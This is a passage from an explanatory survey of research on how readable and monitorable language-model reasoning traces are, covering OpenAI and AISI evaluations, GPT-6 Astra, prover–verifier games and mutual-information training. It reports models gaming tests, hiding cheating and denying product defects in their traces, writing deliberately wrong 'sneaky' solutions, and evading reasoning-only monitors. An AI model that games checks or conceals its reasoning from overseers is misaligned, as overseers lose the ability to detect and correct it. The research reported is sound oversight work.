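Some of the largest commercial models have written stranger sentences than Sullivan and Koller's small models, whose odd sentences any reader could fix. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 repeatedly used words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" in its reasoning traces, sometimes where a reader could not tell why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning with similarly odd wording.

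These words may not all have the same explanation. "Craft" is an ordinary verb for writing something, so the model may often be using it normally but too frequently, as one of the language-model negotiators did with "I appreciate". Other words may be filler with no information. A word with a private meaning, like "punk" for a child in the translation game, would be worse for oversight because it would mislead a reader who assumed the ordinary sense. Counting the odd words cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers could instead replace each one with a plainer word of the same apparent meaning and check whether the model still reaches the same answer, much as Denamganaï reworded descriptions of activations. The published fragments attracted attention because they were striking, so they are a poor guide to how often frontier models write this way.

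### Legible, complete and necessary

A reasoning trace in perfect English can still be a poor guide to what a model is doing. The model may reach its answer for one reason and write down another. Some models can also work out an answer in their activations before writing anything, so they may not need a trace.

A reader can follow every line of a reasoning trace and still miss one of the main causes of the answer, even when the model needed the trace to reach that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports this for a difficult medical diagnosis task, with experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The models needed their traces to reach a diagnosis, and the patient's sex strongly influenced which diagnosis they gave, but the traces almost never mentioned that influence. Researchers had hoped that a trace would reflect the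 computation whenever the model needed to write it. Earlier examples of misleading traces came from tasks that the model could do without writing, so the trace could be a justification added afterwards.

It still helps an overseer if a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem. Similarly, someone who needs paper for a long multiplication leaves working that others can check, instead of only the result. The frontier evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about whether models need to write their reasoning, and much less about whether they use odd vocabulary.

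### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect particular facts about a model's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and work in three ways:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can find evidence in the trace that the change affected the answer.
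- **Process.** Some problems have only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The researchers can check some facts independently, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. The monitor has to predict them from the trace or the model's actions.

The score multiplies two rates:

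g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones. One that flags half of all programs at random scores 0.25.

Chance can distort the results of intervention tests. A model may change its answer between two attempts for reasons unrelated to the hint, and then there is no effect of the hint for a monitor to detect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to such cases.

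In the 2025 tests, most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning trace worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and longer traces revealed more. The main exception was Scruples, a task that tests whether a model changes its judgement to please the user, where models were very hard to monitor.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that outcome-based training quickly makes reasoning useless to an overseer. The researchers had reasons to expect a decline, since length limits could push a model to write less, a model might learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low reward, and random noise in training could make the wording drift. They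 caution that they studied only two runs and that much larger ones might turn out differently.

The result also does not show that people could read the traces. The monitor for the main results was GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model also from OpenAI. If two models have picked up the same unusual vocabulary, one may understand the other better than a person would. Sullivan and Koller found some signs of the reverse in small models, whose separate runs had trouble reading each other, but a model from the same company is still not a neutral substitute for a human reader.

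Model size also affected how easy the reasoning was to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of up to about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Among models of similar capability, a small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the small model requires extra computing power and slightly lowers capability, a loss the researchers call a monitorability tax. They trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

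Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. In these experiments, most of the extra information came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, rather than from its reply to the user.

### Why better pretraining reduces the need to write

Eleven months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what might make models harder to monitor, using two proxies for monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second, CoT controllability, is how well it can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in a different language. A model with high controllability might be able to omit revealing thoughts from its written reasoning.

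OpenAI looked at four influences. Better pretraining (the initial training to predict text) and some changes to the architecture improved no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, but it describes no-CoT capability and controllability as imperfect proxies.

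The pretraining result has the most direct bearing on human data. The researchers measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, the measure that Lewis and colleagues applied to their negotiating agents. Its logarithm has a simple relation to the KL divergence. If P is the distribution that a text comes from and π is the model, then

log-perplexity = H(P) + KL(P‖π)

H(P) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. It stays constant for the same kind of text, so a model can lower its log-perplexity only by moving closer to P. Suppose people continue a sentence with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.693, while a model that gives them 65% and 35% has a log-perplexity of 0.616. H(P) is 0.611 in both cases, so the divergence falls from 0.082 to about 0.006.

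Sullivan and Koller use this same divergence to define language drift, so by their measure a base model that predicts human writing better has drifted less. But according to OpenAI's results, the same improvement lets the finished model do more without visible reasoning. A developer could therefore reduce drift in the base model and still lose some oversight of the finished one.

One likely reason is that people leave most of their thinking out of what they write. A web page may contain "17 × 24 = 408" with no working. To predict the last number, a network must either recall it or calculate it in its activations, because it can't write out intermediate steps first. Text is full of conclusions like this, and a model that predicts them well must have learned some of the missing reasoning. Worked solutions written by people would help a model reason in words, but they would not remove its ability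 to reason in its activations.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues on similar grounds that every frontier developer should publish its base models' perplexities alongside how well the finished models do without written reasoning. The pseudonymous researcher collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated. A correlation across models cannot isolate the effect of perplexity, though, because newer models usually differ from older ones in size, data and design as well.

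If the relation holds, the recent trend is worrying. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. A line with one bend, fitted to these figures, gives two rates of decline:

| Period | Fall in log-perplexity per year | Equivalent fall in perplexity, with natural logarithms |
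|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | About 2% |
| After February 2026 | 0.156 | About 14% |

At the later rate, models improve as much in seven months as they previously did in four years. But that rate is based on models spanning less than a year. OpenAI also measured perplexity on text from its own codebase, so the figures may not reflect how well the models predict ordinary human prose.

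### Can a model control what its trace reveals?

The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their reasoning traces. Larger models had more control, but control fell as reinforcement learning continued. By November, OpenAI researchers had found that reinforcement learning could increase control. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the training tasks or the model, but then the amount of reinforcement learning alone doesn't predict whether control will rise or fall.

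*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models with more control over their reasoning traces are harder to monitor in practice. The ability to write a trace in capital letters is not obviously an ability to leave out an incriminating thought. Research described in the same paper supports this distinction. After researchers trained models on documents about monitoring, some kinds of control, such as the ability to start sentences in a required way, predicted which models would obscure their reasoning, but control over upper and lower case did not. A low controllability score may also mean only that a model has not yet learned to follow this kind of instruction, since a small amount of extra training can raise the score.

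Human text can also contribute to the problem, as the documents in that research illustrate. People publish papers and articles about how developers read reasoning traces, and later models learn from them. A model trained from rules alone, like AlphaZero, could not learn this information.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its system card, a safety report published with the model, the company wrote that Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. On some tests, a monitor that read only the traces did as well, or nearly as well, as it had with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on others, including tests of destructive actions and questions about health.

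Much of the decline in ordinary conditions came from Astra writing less. When it reasoned at greater length, a monitor could still learn a good deal from its traces. Monitors that saw only the model's actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models, and the system OpenAI uses reads both actions and traces. So when traces reveal less, what an overseer can detect does not fall by the same amount.

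Controllability rose sharply. OpenAI compared traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which reduces the effect of Astra's shorter reasoning:

| Model | Traces in which the model followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In adversarial tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning, but apparently not when it needed to write out reasoning that would expose it.

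The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how much mathematics Astra could do without a reasoning trace. AISI used a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle by how long they would take a person. Astra's was around 30 minutes, far above the trend for earlier GPT models. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. AISI also had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

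Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that some of the people arguing about the model had helped write the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Tomek Korbak, who had since worked at OpenAI and defended its explanation of the results. OpenAI acknowledged the decline. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", and OpenAI warned in the system card that similar losses in later models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

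The dispute is mainly about the cause. Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out both direct training pressure on the traces and changes in architecture. Critics replied that the decline was larger than the earlier trend predicted, so greater capability could not fully explain it. They pointed to recurrent depth, in which a network passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it does more computation between tokens. OpenAI said that Astra used only a little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability was small.

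The November study is consistent with both explanations. It found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a trace, as OpenAI's explanation requires, but that some architectural changes do too. To determine how much each contributed to Astra's performance, researchers would have to compare versions of the model with and without recurrent depth at the same perplexity. Outside researchers cannot even repeat the simplest test, because OpenAI has not released the mode in which Astra answers without reasoning.

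Training accidents make it even harder to compare generations of models. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded reasoning traces during the reinforcement learning of several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. Such grading can teach a model to write traces that score well. The company found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

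### The Institute's findings across developers

AISI tests models from several companies before release, so its results depend less on a single developer's methods. In May 2026 it warned that the conditions that make AI systems easy to oversee were likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) followed up in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which reported that many of the properties they had been tracking were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

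AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, among other trends, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Both trends resemble what OpenAI found. AISI does not think that other methods can yet fully replace reading the reasoning traces.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to also cover what people can tell from a system's actions and outputs, so it is broader than legibility. A model could become less monitorable if its trace shrank to two lines, even if those lines were clear. It could also write in a language its overseers cannot read and still be caught deleting a file. So the Institute's results support the claim that oversight is getting harder, but they are not evidence that frontier models increasingly write gibberish.

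### The part that missing demonstrations could play

Pachocki dates OpenAI's confidence in its reasoning models to a 2023 project that enabled pretrained models "to form their own chains of thought". In that respect they resemble R1-Zero, which developed its traces through practice and not by imitating people's worked solutions. This could help explain words like "marinade", since this stage of training has no human examples to keep the wording close to ordinary usage.

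The available evidence cannot confirm this explanation. Developers rarely disclose which demonstrations a commercial model was trained on, and a model trained without them usually also lacks any reward for writing clearly. To separate these two factors, a developer would need to run the same reinforcement learning on two copies of a base model, only one of which was first trained on human-written reasoning, and then have people read the results. OpenAI's two training runs are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning rapidly makes reasoning harder to monitor, but neither had a matching run that began with human demonstrations.

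A lack of human demonstrations is a poor explanation for why models need to write less of their reasoning. Better pretraining contributes to this, and pretraining still relies largely on human text. Astra's short traces are therefore a different problem from the negotiating agents' repeated words. Adding human examples of clear reasoning might make the text Astra still writes easier to read without making it write down more of its thinking.

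Among the influences in OpenAI's November study, model-generated data comes closest to a direct test because it can replace human writing. But the measured change was in controllability, whose connection with monitorability remains uncertain. Model-generated text also doesn't have to be strange. DeepSeek used a language model to rewrite many of R1's early reasoning examples in a more natural style, so the effect of such data probably depends on what developers ask for and which examples they keep.

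## Training models to keep their reasoning readable

The obvious way to stop reasoning traces from drifting is to reward models for writing readable ones. But the reward can depend only on the text, not on whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer. A model can therefore raise its score by writing traces that read better but don't describe that computation any more accurately. R1's language reward, for instance, counts English words regardless of what the model uses them to mean. A method can preserve a trace's wording, its meaning, or its link to the model's answer, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others.

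### The advice to leave traces alone

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which presents work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, reports that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore advises developers of frontier models not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on reasoning traces. If raw traces are unfit for users, a separate model can summarise them or write a cleaned-up version. OpenAI found that light pressure improved the models in its experiments, but it still urges extreme caution because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had started to hide its intent.

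Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect unoptimised reasoning traces to stay useful. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and only the written text can carry the results of later layers back to earlier ones. A long enough chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the trace. Because models tend to use words as people do, people can understand the trace by default. Korbak and colleagues concede that a trace could contain the reasoning a task needs and still omit the incriminating part.

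The advice protects the link between trace and answer, because it gives the model no reward for disguising its reasoning, but it does not protect the wording. If outcome-only training makes a model's language drift away from English, a developer who follows the advice strictly can detect the change but not train against it. The developer could return to an earlier saved version of the model, but would lose whatever the model has learned since.

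It is unclear how often developers would face this choice. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that traces can even become easier to monitor early in outcome-only training, but that this depends strongly on the training data. Diverse data and examples of following instructions were important. Leaving traces alone may therefore be safer with some training data than with others.

Developers may also influence traces without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues note that rewarding answers for sounding good can change the traces, because the same network writes both. Even if developers use a monitor only to find and fix tasks on which models cheat, they could, over several training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

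### Prover–verifier games

Developers can reward solutions that a weaker reader can check, instead of rewarding a readable style. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with two models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a weak model, the verifier, judged them. The prover's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. Both had also learned from some mathematics written by people.

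Training alternated between the two models for several rounds:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.
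3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so an error that had fooled it in one round was less likely to fool it in the next.

The most effective reward compared each solution's score with the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Write V′ for the difference:

reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not

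reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful solution that scores 2 points above average earns a reward of 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. One that scores below average earns −1 even if it is correct, so the prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier scores poorly. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of detecting errors.

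To find out whether people benefited, the researchers gave 75 paid evaluators 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. They compared the helpful prover with its starting version and with a prover trained only to be correct.

When training rewarded only correctness, the solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. A small KL penalty did not prevent this. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that outcome-only training can make reasoning harder for people to follow, because the readers were human and the solutions compared came from the same starting model.

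People judged the helpful prover's final solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's. But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved 80%. OpenAI describes this as half the improvement from correctness-only training, which implies that the starting model solved around 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

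The game also produces a model that is good at writing wrong solutions. In one example from late in training, the problem involves painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calls for four gallons when three would be enough. The rest of the working is sound. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training continued, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten evaluators saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain the decline.

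The results depended on the gap in computing power between the prover and the verifier. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the problems in either case. If the limits are real, developers would have to choose a new verifier as their models improve, and check that each one is a good stand-in for people.

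Prover–verifier games preserve meaning in the sense that a reader can tell whether a solution is right. They don't test whether the solution shows how the prover found its answer. They also need problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of fairly easy problems.

### A separate model for the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tested this on a much smaller scale in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions. It earned reward for keeping the solver's answer and, when that answer was right, for convincing a verifier. A "sneaky" translator supplied convincing wrong solutions, and it received the correct answer so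 that it could avoid it. The solver and translators had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee note that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have limited its performance.

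The translations were not tested on people. Even if people found them clear, they would be more useful for checking answers than for detecting misconduct. The translator writes its explanation after the solver has finished, so the explanation could leave out whatever an overseer most needs to know. The solver's own trace could still drift away from what people can understand.

Models trained by different developers show a weaker form of the trade-off between accuracy and legibility. Roytburg and colleagues found that, across 12 open models, more accurate models tended to write reasoning traces that helped weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception. It was among the most accurate, and its traces helped weaker models most, although they were also long and repetitive.

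### Rewarding the link between trace and answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for predicting what the model does next. Write X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output that follows. They try to increase the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X)

which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, the model writes n traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for trace zᵢ, with its output oᵢ, is

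rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term uses the probability of the output after its own trace, and the second uses its average probability after all n traces.

Suppose there are four traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the difference in brackets is log(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.07. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the difference would be zero, because an overseer would learn nothing about the output from reading the trace.

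The formula uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label outputs as good or bad. No monitor grades the traces either, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The researchers also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, which concentrates training on the rest.

Rewarding mutual information alone would allow a private code, as the reward in the small signalling games did. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's outputs for a given trace can move from its original ones, measured by χ² divergence, an alternative to KL divergence. The mutual-information reward changes only how the model writes traces, while the limit applies to how it responds to them. The limit works somewhat like the fixed partner in the negotiation experiments.

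Two weaknesses remain. If the original model uses odd words in its reasoning, the limit preserves those uses too. A trace that only states the answer also predicts the output very well without giving any reasons. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract the information.

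### Three models with damaged traces

The researchers tested the method on models whose traces they had deliberately made less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to shorten its reasoning. A language model graded the traces for legibility and for including all the necessary steps, using the two scales that Emmons and colleagues proposed, and the researchers combined the grades. On a set of graduate-level science questions, shortening had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The table shows the results for the more heavily shortened version, with the looser of two limits on change.

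| Test | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original → shortened → after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% → 44.3% → 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% → 75.5% → 76.7% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% → 58.8% → 64.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but here it recovered between about a quarter and just over half. It also raised accuracy, though not to the original level. In an appendix table, the recovered model scored 3.465 on the science questions, lower than the 3.480 reported before recovery. The two figures probably come from separate gradings, so the recovery percentages are somewhat uncertain.

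In the other two cases, the model had learned to conceal misconduct. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had learned to write programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, without revealing this in its reasoning traces. Another copy of GPT-OSS-120B had learned, from invented documents about monitoring, to deny product defects to customers and obscure its reasons for doing so.

| Model | Cheated or denied a defect | Cases that a monitor caught |
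|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before recovery | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen, mutual information only | 10.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen, with the limit on change | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS, before recovery | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS, mutual information only | 0% | No cases left |
| GPT-OSS, with the limit on change | 24.5% | 93.1% |

Training without the limit made Qwen less useful, although its results look better in this table. Only 20.7% of Qwen's programs were correct, compared with 48.6% with the limit, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs that didn't cheat, compared with 3.9%. Even with the limit, the monitor missed more than 60% of Qwen's remaining cheating.

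The fall in cheating is surprising, because the reward includes no term for honesty or correct code. To find the cause, the researchers swapped traces between the old and new versions of Qwen. When the old version continued from the new version's traces, 47.6% of its programs were correct, close to the new version's 48.2%. When the new version continued from the old traces, only 10.8% were correct. So the new traces changed the behaviour, and the old version responded to them much as the new one did. This is good evidence against a newly invented private code, at least in this model.

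The method also helped models that the researchers had not damaged. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with it, two monitors could better predict from part of a trace whether the model would give an unsafe answer. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points on three sets of safety tests. For the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on the science, general-knowledge and mathematics tests changed by between −0.8 and +2.9 points. With the looser limit, however, its average trace on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115, so the main drawback in that case was extra computation.

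This is the most direct attempt to strengthen the link between a model's reasoning trace and its answer, and the model was large for such an experiment, at 120 billion parameters. But the readers were language models, so the results don't show that people would understand the traces better. The researchers have yet to test whether the gains survive further training, or whether the method works on concealment that arises on its own.

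### What developers say they do

OpenAI's public policy is close to its own advice. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the company's "ongoing commitment" not to optimise its frontier models' traces directly. OpenAI also promised to report how well models can control their traces, alongside monitorability, in system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards. DeepSeek, by contrast, optimised R1's traces directly with a language reward.

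Following such a policy has proved difficult, as OpenAI's accidental grading of traces showed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes similar errors at Anthropic. Anthropic reported that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier fault had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces. The reward could therefore have depended on what the exposed traces said, though the models did not necessarily learn to hide anything. This possibility makes it harder to treat those models as examples of what happens when developers leave traces alone.

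In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to do more than avoid direct pressure on reasoning traces. They wanted developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when deciding whether to continue training or release a model. They did not ask developers to show raw traces to users, because doing so could create pressure to make the traces look safe.

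They did not say how much monitorability would be enough to rely on. They also thought that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made a model much better behaved. Publishing the results does not necessarily change a developer's decision to release a model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline it had reported.
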